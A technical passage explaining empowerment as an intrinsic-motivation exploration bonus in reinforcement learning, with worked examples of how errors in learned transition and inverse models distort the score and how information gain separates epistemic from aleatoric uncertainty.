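# Empowerment as an exploration bonus in reinforcement learning, and the effect of model error

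## What empowerment is and why it might help an agent explore

Empowerment measures, in bits or nats, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent observes afterwards. A robot in the middle of an open room has more of it than a robot wedged in a corner, and a robot with dead motors has none. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a general-purpose drive that might guide animals and machines when they have no specific goal. Reinforcement learning researchers later used it as an exploration bonus, a term that makes a learning agent try more of its environment than it otherwise would. But computing empowerment requires knowing what each action does, and an agent that still needs to explore does not know this yet.

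### Rewards that chance rarely finds

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training a program, the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. In the standard setting (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action according to its policy (a rule that assigns actions to states), and then receives a new state and a numerical reward. Its goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. It usually doesn't know the transition probabilities at first (the chance of each next state given the current state and action), so it has to learn by acting.

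The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. This works when rewards come often but fails when they are sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the video game Montezuma's Revenge as the usual example. The player moves between rooms collecting keys and torches, and scores only on finding an object or reaching an exit. To see how badly random exploration can do, suppose a reward lies twenty steps down a corridor and one wrong step sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses between forward and back by coin flip succeeds about once in a million attempts, and each extra step doubles the number of attempts needed. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, attribute this inefficiency to random exploration ignoring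 how uncertain the agent is about an action. The agent keeps retrying actions it already knows to be bad, and learning times can grow exponentially with the number of states.

An exploration bonus gives the agent a reward signal to follow in the meantime. Most commonly, the agent learns from r + βb, where r is the task reward, b the bonus and β a weight. According to *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), b is typically a proxy for how rarely the agent has visited a state, such as the prediction error of a learned model. Empowerment, when used as b, is instead high in states where the agent has a lot of control, regardless of how often it has visited them.

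### The definition

Klyubin and colleagues started from the board game Othello, where players do well by keeping many moves available. Counting moves is too crude as a general measure, since two actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. So they borrowed from the theory of communication. Treat the agent's action as a signal sent into the world and its later observation as the signal received. The capacity of that channel, the most information that any way of choosing actions could get through it, is the empowerment of the state:

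E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A the action, S′ the next state, and p(a) a probability distribution over actions. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. In the original definition, S′ is whatever the agent's sensors register, which matters if the agent cannot see everything it affects. In an example from the 2005 paper, you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but that control adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result.

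There are two working forms of the mutual information. One is a difference of entropies, where the entropy H of a distribution is its average uncertainty, −Σ p log p:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H(S′ | s) is large when many next states are possible. H(S′ | A, s) is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. A state has high empowerment if many next states are possible and the agent's action determines which one occurs.

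The other form is an average of log-ratios:

I(A; S′ | s) = Σ p(a) · D( p(s′ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ | s) ), summed over the actions a

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are the same. The transition model estimates p(s′ | s, a), and the marginal model estimates p(s′ | s), the distribution of the next state when the action is unknown. This marginal is the mixture Σ p(a) p(s′ | s, a). Writing out both entropies and combining their logarithms turns one form into the other, but only if the marginal is exactly that mixture.

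Some small cases show how the terms behave. In each, the agent picks one of four actions with equal probability. Values are in bits.

| What the four actions do | H(S′ given s) | H(S′ given A, s) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead to four different states | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All lead to the same state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each leads to one of four states at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lead to four different states, but one time in five a random direction replaces the chosen one | 2 | 0.85 | 1.15 |

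Outcomes vary as much in the pure-noise case as in the case with four dependable exits, but every action has the same outcome distribution as the mixture, so every divergence is zero and so is empowerment. Even a modest slip rate of one in five removes more than two fifths of the agent's influence, although the agent still gets its intended result 85% of the time.

Empowerment is maximised over action distributions because giving every action equal probability can understate how much choice an agent has. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of a state with a hundred actions, ninety-nine of which lead to one outcome and the last to another. Equal probabilities give about 0.05 nats, as if the agent had hardly any choice. The maximum is 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the correct value for two options.

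The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. It starts with equal probabilities and computes the divergence of each action's outcome distribution from the current marginal. It then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of that divergence, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats until the value settles. This shifts probability from redundant actions to those with distinctive outcomes. In the hundred-action example, one round is enough to reach the maximum, raising the odd action's probability from 0.01 to 0.5.

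### Looking several steps ahead

One action rarely changes much, so researchers usually use n-step empowerment, which replaces the single action with a sequence of n actions and the next state with the state after the last action. In the standard version, the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and does not adjust it in response to the states it reaches along the way.

If each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive in *Empowerment*. They reproduce a map of a ten-by-ten maze in which the agent can step in four directions or stand still. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst position, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, where it can reach 46. On an open grid without walls, the agent could reach 61 cells.

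Empowerment takes a lot of computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps, almost ten million over ten, and about 95 trillion over twenty. When outcomes are noisy, the agent has to compare each sequence's outcome distribution with the rest instead of just counting endpoints. In Jung and colleagues' algorithm, the computation per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Looking further ahead may still barely raise the score. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) point out in *Keep Your Options Open* that in a plain grid, empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

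The maximisation over distributions also matters more as n grows. Jung and colleagues give a three-state example in which one state offers two clearly different outcomes, but most long sequences end in a trap. When all sequences are equally likely, the effective number of outcomes from that state falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, while the maximised value stays at 2.

Choosing the horizon n is a judgement call. Anything beyond the horizon has no effect on the score, so an agent with a short horizon gets no signal from a movable box across the room until the box comes within range. But a very long horizon is no better. In Salge and colleagues' hundred-step version of the maze, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell has the same empowerment and the map doesn't favour any direction.

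### A taxi with no fares

The taxi grid, a standard test problem, best shows why anyone would use empowerment to explore. A taxi drives on a five-by-five grid with four marked locations. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to another. The taxi has six actions. It can move in four directions, pick up the passenger, or drop the passenger off. Each move goes in a random direction 20% of the time, and picking up and dropping off have an effect only in the right place. The possible taxi positions, passenger positions, and destinations combine to give 500 states.

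Jung and colleagues computed 3-step empowerment for every state, using the true transition probabilities and no reward. Values range from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to roughly 5 to 16 distinct outcomes. Corners score low and the centre scores high, as in a maze. The cell where the passenger waits also stands out, as do the cells up to two moves away. From any of these cells, the taxi can pick up the passenger within three actions, which adds outcomes it could not otherwise bring about. Once the passenger is aboard, the destination stands out instead, and more strongly, because a delivery ends the episode and puts the taxi back in the centre.

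These are the places the taxi would have to visit to do its job, although the algorithm was told nothing about the job. It did, however, have full knowledge of the dynamics when it computed the empowerment values. Jung and colleagues expected an agent moving toward higher empowerment to cover the environment far more sensibly than a random one, but they did not test this on the taxi. The grid also suits empowerment because the passenger is the only thing in it to interact with. In a world full of controllable but useless objects, empowerment would be high around those too.

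### The case for the bonus

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) argues for using empowerment as an exploration bonus because an agent in a high-empowerment state can reach more distinct futures, so there is more to discover around it. In a dead end, the agent can bring about little and has little reason to stay. The paper gives the example of picking up a key, which opens a door to a room. A method that treats all unvisited states alike would not favor the key over any other unvisited state.

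For years, the link between empowerment and well-connected states rested on examples like the maze. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved a version of it. From a given state, an agent can produce a set of distributions over future states. One central distribution minimises the largest divergence to any distribution in that set, and this minimised value equals the state's empowerment. An empowered state is therefore central, though not necessarily in the geometric sense. In their grid world with a key, the agent that maximises empowerment fetches the key before going to the middle of the room, because the middle gives access to less without the key.

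They also proved a result about later tasks whose rewards are unknown in advance. Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the same normal distribution with mean zero. If the set of states is finite and rewards are suitably scaled, the agent's average return from its best available behaviour is at least about half its mutual information in nats. This supports the idea that control is useful before anyone has set a goal. Ji and colleagues also describe the result's limits. Because it gives only a lower bound, a state with higher empowerment than another can still be a worse place to start. The bound also fails for continuous states. There, an agent may be able to produce any number of distinguishable outcomes that are all very close together, so its empowerment can be arbitrarily large while its choices make almost no difference to any smooth reward.

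These points don't quite amount to an argument about exploration, because an agent can have access to many states without having anything to learn from them. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment "is not designed to *explore* the environment". They describe it as a way to pick out preferred states once the local dynamics are known, and as a complement to curiosity-based methods. If an agent has plenty of control where it is, maximising empowerment gives it no reason to explore, even if it knows little about its surroundings.

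### An agent that stays put

One objection to using empowerment as an exploration bonus is that an agent rewarded for being in a high-empowerment state may stay there. Unlike a novelty bonus, which shrinks with each visit to a state, an empowerment bonus doesn't wear off, because a crossroads still has four exits however often the agent has visited it.

Even a small empowerment bonus can keep an agent from pursuing the task's reward. Empowerment in the taxi grid ranges from 1.55 to 2.75 nats. Suppose the bonus has a weight β of 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, so that each step of delay takes 1% off the value of a reward. Staying permanently in the highest-empowerment state then earns 0.012 more per step than staying in the lowest, or 1.2 more in total after discounting. If the task's only reward is a single 1, behind a one-way door into the low-empowerment region, the agent does better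 by never going through the door. Garg and colleagues raise this objection to adding empowerment directly to the reward, and they design their bonus so that the agent loses nothing by leaving. Other designs phase out the bonus, or base it on changes in empowerment instead of its level.

### What an agent could do and what it does

Everything so far concerns potential empowerment, the most influence any policy could have from a state. Klyubin and colleagues wrote that their measure "quantifies what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does." Effective empowerment is the influence one specific policy has. At a crossroads with four exits that always work, potential empowerment is 2 bits. An agent that always goes north has zero effective empowerment there, and one that chooses north or south by a fair coin toss has 1 bit.

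Recent work usually defines both in terms of skills. A skill z is an extra input to the policy, so that each value of z produces a different behaviour, and the behaviour can react to events in a way that a fixed sequence of actions cannot. In the version that Garg and colleagues use, the agent draws one of K skills with equal probability, and s⁺ is the state at a random later moment, with near moments likelier than distant ones. The effective empowerment of a policy π is then

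Ẽ(s; π) = (1/K) Σ D( pᶻ(s⁺ | s) ‖ p(s⁺ | s) ), summed over the skills z

where pᶻ(s⁺ | s) is the distribution of future states under skill z and p(s⁺ | s) is the average over all skills. It is the log-ratio form again, with skills in place of actions. Potential empowerment is the maximum over π, so the effective value can never exceed it, and neither can exceed log K.

Maximising potential empowerment leads to different behaviour from maximising effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues picture a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. The robot goes to the summit, where every trail is open to it, if it maximises potential empowerment, but goes down by a different trail for each skill if it maximises effective empowerment. Most methods that learn skills this way maximise effective empowerment, even when their papers use the general term "empowerment". The difference matters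 for an exploration bonus because potential empowerment is a fixed property of the environment, whereas effective empowerment changes with the policy. With a bonus based on effective empowerment, an untrained agent will score a promising state as worthless if it has not yet learned to do anything there.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Both forms of the definition use probabilities, and a probability can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes, like the roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks as the agent learns. Osband and colleagues stress this distinction because efficient exploration should seek outcomes that are unknown, not ones that are merely random. Bonuses based on prediction error tend to confuse the two. The standard example is the "noisy TV", which *VDSC* (2024) lists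 among the known problems of such methods. A source of unpredictable noise keeps producing prediction errors, so the agent keeps earning its bonus by watching the screen and neglects the task.

When computed with the true probabilities, empowerment is unaffected by noise that the agent's actions do not influence. The noise appears equally in the entropies H(S′ | s) and H(S′ | A, s), so the subtraction removes it. A learned model, however, can make controllable outcomes look like noise. Suppose an agent faces two levers that it has never pulled. The left lever lights a red lamp and the right lever a green one, so the state has an empowerment of 1 bit. The model has no data and gives red and green equal probability for either lever. Both entropies are therefore 1 bit and the computed empowerment is zero, the same as for a pair of broken levers that light the lamps at random. Only the working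 pair would give the agent both control and information gain, the expected reduction in its uncertainty about its model.

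## How errors in a learned transition model distort the score

When an agent computes its empowerment from a learned model, the score describes the model, which may differ from the environment. In their 2013 introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues call the result "the agent's approximation of its own empowerment" and note that a poor world model can skew it. An agent acting on its own has nothing better to use. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) require that an agent be able to compute any drive like empowerment from its own sensor values and world model, without outside feedback.

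Model errors can make the score too low or too high, and the example of the two levers with red and green lamps shows both. The lever calculations, like the other small made-up cases, are illustrations and not experimental results.

### Missed control and false control

The untrained model from the earlier example scores the working levers at zero instead of their true 1 bit. This is missed control.

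How fast the score recovers depends on how the model turns counts into probabilities. If it uses raw counts, one pull of each lever gives the observed colour a probability of 1 and brings the score to the correct 1 bit. A more cautious estimate adds one imaginary red and one imaginary green to each lever's counts. After one real pull of each lever, the observed colour then has a probability of two thirds, and the score is only 0.08 bits.

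At the broken levers, a fair coin picks the lamp, so the score should stay at zero. But after one pull of each lever, the two observed colours differ half the time. When they differ, the raw-count model predicts that each lever always produces its own colour, and the score is 1 bit. When they match, the score is zero. On average, the model overestimates the score by 0.5 bits.

| Pulls of each lever | Working levers, raw counts | Working levers, cautious model | Broken levers, raw counts | Broken levers, cautious model |
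|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.92 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

(Average scores in bits.)

A cautious model removes most of the false control, but it also misses real control for a long time. No model can avoid both errors from the start. An agent that has pulled each of two levers once and seen red, then green, has the same data whether or not the levers control the color, so it must give a working pair and a broken pair the same score.

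The errors at the broken levers don't cancel out, because mutual information is never negative. When its true value is zero, every chance difference between the levers raises the score. Maximising over action distributions raises it a little further, because this also favours actions whose outcomes look distinctive only by luck.

False control gets worse with more actions or more finely measured outcomes. Salge and colleagues warn that with sparse samples, each action often has only one recorded outcome, different from all the others. In every state, the score then equals the logarithm of the number of actions. An agent with sixteen levers that each set a dial to a random reading would score 4 bits after one pull of each, if the readings all differed, though it has no control over the dial. Sorting the readings into wide bins reduces this error but introduces others. In an example from the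 same work, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the model rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have a choice between two outcomes, 1 and 2, when it is at 1.5 but no choice when it is at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere.

More data does not always correct missed control either. Suppose two rooms have working levers wired in opposite ways, and the agent cannot tell the rooms apart. Its model averages over both rooms and predicts red half the time for either lever, so the score stays at zero even after a million pulls. For fixed action probabilities, mutual information is convex in the transition probabilities, so an averaged model never scores higher than the average score of the models it combines. Salge and colleagues give the matching inequality for states, in which an agent that lumps together states with different dynamics computes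 an empowerment no higher, on average, than one that tells them apart.

Uncertainty about which action leads to which outcome can also lower the score. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that left leads to red and right to green, or the reverse. Empowerment is 1 bit under either possibility, but 0 bits under their average, in which both actions have the same 50% chance of leading to red. Averaging treats the agent's epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric, as if the outcomes themselves were random.

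### How much noise to assume

When states are continuous, the designer must choose how far apart two outcomes have to be to count as different. In a deterministic simulator, almost every action sequence ends in a slightly different state. Each sequence then counts as a separate outcome, and the score reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of sequences. Jung and colleagues therefore add artificial Gaussian noise to the transitions and interpret it as limited precision in the agent's actions or sensors.

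The amount matters a great deal. As an illustration, take two actions whose outcomes lie one unit apart.

| Assumed standard deviation of the noise | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

If the learned model predicts too little noise, the score is already at its maximum, so the agent gains nothing by moving to a state where the outcomes of its actions lie farther apart. If the model predicts too much noise, all actions look alike. In both cases the score is nearly the same everywhere and can't guide the agent's exploration.

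Jung and colleagues encountered this problem in three simulated machines whose dynamics they knew. For a pendulum with five possible motor forces and a three-step horizon, there are 125 action sequences, so empowerment can be at most 4.83 nats. They set the noise variance to 0.01 for the pendulum and a two-link gymnast robot, and to 0.001 for a bicycle. The right variance depends on the horizon and on how often the controls can change, and they report no way to find it except trial and error.

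A wrong noise level can also change which state scores highest. Salge and colleagues saw a similar effect in a pendulum when they varied the assumed strength of the motor. With a weak motor, the upright position had high empowerment and the hanging position had little. With a stronger motor, a ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and the agent stayed there instead of swinging up. Their formula uses only the ratio of the action's power to the noise, so underestimating the noise has the same effect as overestimating the motor's strength.

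For example, in a hypothetical state X, the agent can push the outcome in only one direction, with a variance of 10. In state Y, it can push in two directions, with a variance of 2 in each. Each direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + push variance / noise variance) bits. If the noise variance is 10, X scores 0.50 bits and Y scores 0.26. If it is 0.1, X scores 3.33 and Y scores 4.39. One strong influence is worth more than two weak ones only when the noise is high enough. An agent that mistook one of these noise levels for the other would head for the wrong state, even if it predicted the average effect of every action perfectly.

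### Errors that grow with the horizon

Computing empowerment over several steps requires predicting several steps ahead, but a transition model typically predicts only one. The agent has to chain its predictions, and the errors accumulate. Whether the score ends up too high or too low depends on what happens to the uncertainty at each step.

Jung and colleagues approximate multi-step predictions by passing only the mean of each predicted next-state distribution to the next step. The final prediction therefore includes only the uncertainty from the last step. They note that this tends to underestimate the variance, but consider the error negligible over the three to five steps they use.

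The error is not always negligible. Suppose each step adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. After five steps the true standard deviation is √5·σ (about 2.2σ), but the shortcut still gives σ. Two action sequences whose mean outcomes lie 2σ apart then score 0.49 bits instead of 0.13. If the dynamics also multiply every deviation by 1.5 at each step, as an unstable machine might, the true standard deviation after five steps is 6.7σ.

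Carrying the uncertainty forward removes this source of false control, but it makes missed control worse if the one-step model is too uncertain. For example, if an agent sets a switch once and the switch then stays put, the true value is 1 bit at any horizon. If the model wrongly includes a 10% chance of a flip at every step, including the first, the error compounds, and the score is 0.53 bits after one step and 0.08 after five.

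### Guessing the action instead of the outcome

Learning a transition model is hard when the state is an image. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by training an inverse model, a neural network that predicts which actions the agent took, given the states before and after.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, explains why inferring the action from two successive states is usually easier than predicting the next state. An agent in the central cell of a small grid can reach four next states, but only one action fits any given move between neighbouring cells. A forward model that describes the next state by a single bell curve would centre the curve between the four cells, where the agent never lands, and spread it widely.

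The method relies on the symmetry of mutual information. Knowing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the action by as much as knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

Writing out the entropies turns this into an average over the actions a that the agent takes in state s and the next states s′ that follow:

I(A; S′ | s) = average of [ log p(a | s, s′) − log p(a | s) ]

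The agent knows p(a | s), because that is its own rule for choosing actions. It doesn't know p(a | s, s′), the true inverse model, and has only a learned version, q(a | s, s′). Adding and subtracting log q inside the average gives two parts:

I(A; S′ | s) = average of [ log q(a | s, s′) − log p(a | s) ] + average of [ log p(a | s, s′) − log q(a | s, s′) ]

For a given next state, the second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learned inverse model from the true one. A divergence is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the result smaller. What remains is the variational lower bound:

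Î(s) = average of [ log q(a | s, s′) − log p(a | s) ] ≤ I(A; S′ | s) ≤ E(s)

The gap between Î and I is exactly the part left out:

I(A; S′ | s) − Î(s) = average over s′ of D( p(a | s, s′) ‖ q(a | s, s′) )

*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) states the gap in this form. The gap closes only when the learned inverse model equals the true one. The second inequality arises because, as Belikov notes, the agent's way of choosing actions may not achieve the maximum in that state.

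A poor inverse model makes the score too low. At the working levers, an untrained network gives each lever a probability of one half after either colour, so the bound is zero, 1 bit below the true empowerment. A network that gives the correct lever a probability of 0.8 scores 0.68 bits. One that gives it 0.2 scores −1.32 bits, although true empowerment cannot be negative.

Model error can distort comparisons between states. Suppose a room has four reliable exits, so its true empowerment is 2 bits, but the learned model gives the correct exit a probability of only one half. The room then scores 1 bit, the same as a room with two exits that the model predicts perfectly.

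An inverse model can also go out of date, which a correct transition model does not do in a fixed environment. The best guess about which action the agent took depends on how often the agent takes each action. Suppose the agent has two broken levers and used to pull the left one nine times out of ten, and the inverse model learned this. If the agent now pulls both equally often, the score is −0.74 bits until the model learns the new frequencies.

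### When the lower bound is not a lower bound

A variational estimate can miss control that exists, and it can also show control that doesn't exist unless it is averaged over real transitions that the network has not already fitted. Suppose the agent trains on one pull of each broken lever and then computes the score from those same two pulls. Half the time, the colours differ and the network identifies the action perfectly, so the average score is 0.5 bits, the same as with raw counts.

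Karl and colleagues instead average over transitions from a dynamics model, which lets them adjust the policy by following gradients through the model. Their method assumes a high-quality model, and they learn one from data when none is available. If the learned model gives the agent control that it lacks in the real environment, the bound applies to empowerment in the model and may be well above the agent's real empowerment.

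Mohamed and Rezende's method needs no dynamics model, because the transition probabilities enter its formula only through an average that the agent can estimate from experience. But they compute this average on batches of recent experience, and the final score comes from another network trained to match the bound by minimising squared error. That network's score can be too high in some states and too low in others.

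The approximation worked well when tested against exact values from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in simple rooms with at most 400 states, using a five-step horizon. The networks received only images of 20 by 20 pixels. Both methods put the highest empowerment in the same places: the centre of a large room, the middle of a cross-shaped one, and near the doors between two connected rooms. For the two connected rooms, the correlation with the exact values was 1.00 and R² was 0.90. This could happen if the estimates ranked the positions correctly but were somewhat off in level, which wouldn't affect an agent that simply moves towards the highest score. However, an agent can cover rooms this small fairly evenly, so the comparison doesn't test the harder case for exploration, where the agent knows some regions well and others hardly at all.

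### Why underrated states stay underrated

The discussion so far assumes a fixed dataset, but an agent that follows the score also uses it to choose where to collect data. If a state's score is too high, the agent goes there and collects observations that bring the score down. A score that is too low persists, because the agent stays away from that state and never gets the observations that would raise it.

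Suppose an agent always goes to the place with the highest score and already has a well-understood place worth 0.5 bits. It has also pulled each of two broken levers once, and the colours happened to differ. Estimated from raw counts, the levers score 1 bit, so the agent goes back to them. Three times out of four, one more pull of each lever lowers the score to 0.32 bits or less, and the agent leaves after wasting a few pulls.

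Suppose the levers light the right lamp nine times out of ten. Their true value is 0.53 bits, slightly better than the alternative. But there is an 18% chance that the first two pulls show the same colour. The agent then scores the levers at zero and leaves, and the bonus discourages it from returning and discovering its mistake. Occasional random actions or a nearby task reward could still bring it back by accident. An agent with the cautious model would not have tried the levers at all.

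Methods that learn skills can get stuck even when the agent doesn't avoid any states. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) describes how this happens when an inverse model predicts which skill the agent was using. A poorly trained inverse model gives every skill much the same reward, so the policy hardly changes and the skills remain hard to tell apart. The inverse model then has little new to learn from, and the reward stays the same. The agent may visit a state many times and still underestimate its control there, because it never does anything that would reveal it.

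Noise can strongly repel an agent that maximises empowerment. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated a disc that steered towards high four-step empowerment while a second disc approached it. To compute each score, they simulated 625 action sequences ten times each. When the second disc moved in a straight line, and the simulations took this into account, the first disc showed no reluctance to collide with it, and most of its paths ended in a collision. When the second disc turned at random, only three paths ended in a collision. Collisions with the random disc reduced empowerment mainly because they made the first disc's later position uncertain.

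The first disc did not learn anything in this experiment. Its scores came from the real simulator, and the second disc's turns were actually random. But Salge and colleagues argue that an agent would also avoid anything it has not modelled properly, since only its ability to predict the other disc matters. If they are right, an agent would avoid a perfectly regular neighbour until it had learned the pattern. The argument follows from how the score treats uncertainty, but they did not test it with a learning agent.

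In their general introduction, Salge and colleagues left open how an agent could distinguish states that are truly random from those it doesn't yet know well. A low score is correct for a random state, but for an unfamiliar one it is a reason to investigate. One answer is to raise the score of uncertain actions by hand, as Jung and colleagues did in a pendulum task where the agent learns the dynamics. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* offers another answer as speculation. Meeting an unpredictable neighbour lowers the agent's empowerment over a short horizon, but over a longer one it may teach the agent to predict the neighbour and so give it more control the next time they meet.

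## When an uncertain state is worth visiting

A state can have a low empowerment score either because the agent's actions there have random effects or because they have reliable effects that the agent has not learned yet. Information gain can distinguish these two cases.

### Splitting the uncertainty in a prediction

Suppose the agent keeps a set of possible transition models, each with a probability, and let Θ stand for the true one. Θ is independent of the action A, because the agent cannot base its choice on a fact it does not know, and choosing an action does not change how the environment works. The information gain is then

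I(Θ; S′ | A) = H(S′ | A) − H(S′ | A, Θ)

Every term also depends on the current state and the data so far, which the notation leaves out. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty in the averaged model's prediction. H(S′ | A, Θ) is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which model was true. The difference between them is large when the possible models make confident predictions that disagree, and zero when they all make the same prediction, even if that prediction is a coin toss.

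Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate information gain with an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each learn the dynamics. They subtract the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. In a simple curve-fitting example, they put the strongest noise in a middle region where the networks had plenty of data. The total predicted entropy peaked there, but the information gain stayed low.

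To relate information gain to control, take the information that the action and the model together give about the outcome, then add and subtract H(S′ | A):

I(A, Θ; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A, Θ)

= [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ] + [ H(S′ | A) − H(S′ | A, Θ) ]

= I(A; S′) + I(Θ; S′ | A)

The first term is the agent's estimated control, which becomes its estimated empowerment when the action probabilities maximise it. The second is the information gain. Moving the leftover entropy to the other side splits the whole uncertainty of the prediction into three parts:

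H(S′) = I(A; S′) + I(Θ; S′ | A) + H(S′ | A, Θ)

The entropy of the agent's prediction is the sum of estimated control, epistemic uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty. If the total and the aleatoric part are fixed, each extra bit of epistemic uncertainty reduces estimated control by one bit. For example, suppose the prediction has 2 bits of entropy, of which 0.5 bits are aleatoric. Estimated control is then 1.5 bits if there is no epistemic uncertainty, but only 0.5 bits if there is 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty.

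An agent that maximises empowerment alone may therefore avoid the states it has yet to learn about. It doesn't always do so, because an unfamiliar state may also make more outcomes seem possible. H(S′) then rises too, and the empowerment score may stay the same or increase.

### An unlabelled switch

An agent has an unlabeled switch with two positions. One position turns a lamp on and the other turns it off, and the agent thinks the two possible wirings are equally likely. Under the averaged model, the lamp has an even chance of being on in either position, so estimated empowerment is 0 bits. The expected information gain is 1 bit, because a single trial will reveal the wiring. Suppose the agent moves the switch up and the lamp lights. Only one wiring fits that result, so the agent now knows how to turn the lamp on and off. Its estimated empowerment rises to 1 bit, and the expected information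 gain from another trial falls to 0.

A coin whose outcome doesn't depend on the agent's actions can look just as uncertain as the switch. The table compares them in bits, assuming the agent is equally likely to take either of its two actions. For the coin of unknown bias, the agent initially treats every probability of heads as equally plausible.

| Situation | Outcome entropy | Estimated empowerment | Information gain | Aleatoric uncertainty |
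|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, before any trial | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch, after one trial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin that the agent knows to be fair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin of unknown bias, before the first toss | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| The same coin, after five heads and five tails | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

An agent that maximises only empowerment has no reason to prefer the untried switch to the fair coin. One that maximises only information gain tries the switch once and then has no reason to return to it, even though the switch has become useful. The sum of empowerment and information gain is 1 bit for the switch both before and after the trial, and 0 for the fair coin.

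### What makes the information useful

If an agent's goal is control, uncertainty is worth seeking when it is epistemic, the agent can resolve it, and the agent can later use what it learns to control something. A fair coin fails the first condition because its uncertainty is all aleatoric.

Suppose instead that the switch works a lamp in a locked room. The agent is still unsure about the wiring, but it sees the same thing whatever it does, so its information gain is zero. Whether an agent can resolve its uncertainty also depends on how it learns. Schmidhuber (2010) gives the example of the decimal digits of π. A short program can compute them all, but a simple statistical learner that sees a limited window of earlier digits can only guess the next one.

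The coin of unknown bias fails because the agent can learn the bias but can't do anything with it. There is a way to calculate how much of what an agent learns will be useful for control. The chain rule for mutual information also lets us split the earlier total in the other order:

I(A, Θ; S′) = I(Θ; S′) + I(A; S′ | Θ)

Setting the two versions equal and rearranging gives

I(A; S′ | Θ) − I(A; S′) = I(Θ; S′ | A) − I(Θ; S′)

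The left side is the average rise in control if the agent learned the true model and kept the same action probabilities. The right side is the information gain minus what an onlooker could learn from the outcome without knowing the action, so information helps with control only if it concerns the link between actions and outcomes. An onlooker learns as much about the coin's bias as the agent does, so the rise in control is 0.28 − 0.28 = 0. An onlooker who sees the lamp but not the position of the switch learns nothing about the wiring, so the rise there is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

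The formula assumes that the true model stays the same. If someone rewired the switch at random after every trial, each trial would still give the agent 1 bit of information, but about a wiring that no longer existed.

### The noisy television

A bonus based on prediction error does not reflect these distinctions, so it can keep an agent watching a noisy television. Schmidhuber describes the same drawback in his own 1990 design, which rewarded the agent in proportion to its model's errors. The design was based on the assumption that the model would improve wherever its errors were high, but errors can also come from noise or the limits of the network.

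*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds a minimal version of the noisy-television problem, a 30 by 30 grid in which the model must predict the 200 black or white pixels that the agent sees in each cell. In half of the grid, the pixels are randomly redrawn on every visit. The best prediction there is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of about 7.07 (√200 × 0.5) however long the agent trains, so a bonus proportional to that error never falls to zero.

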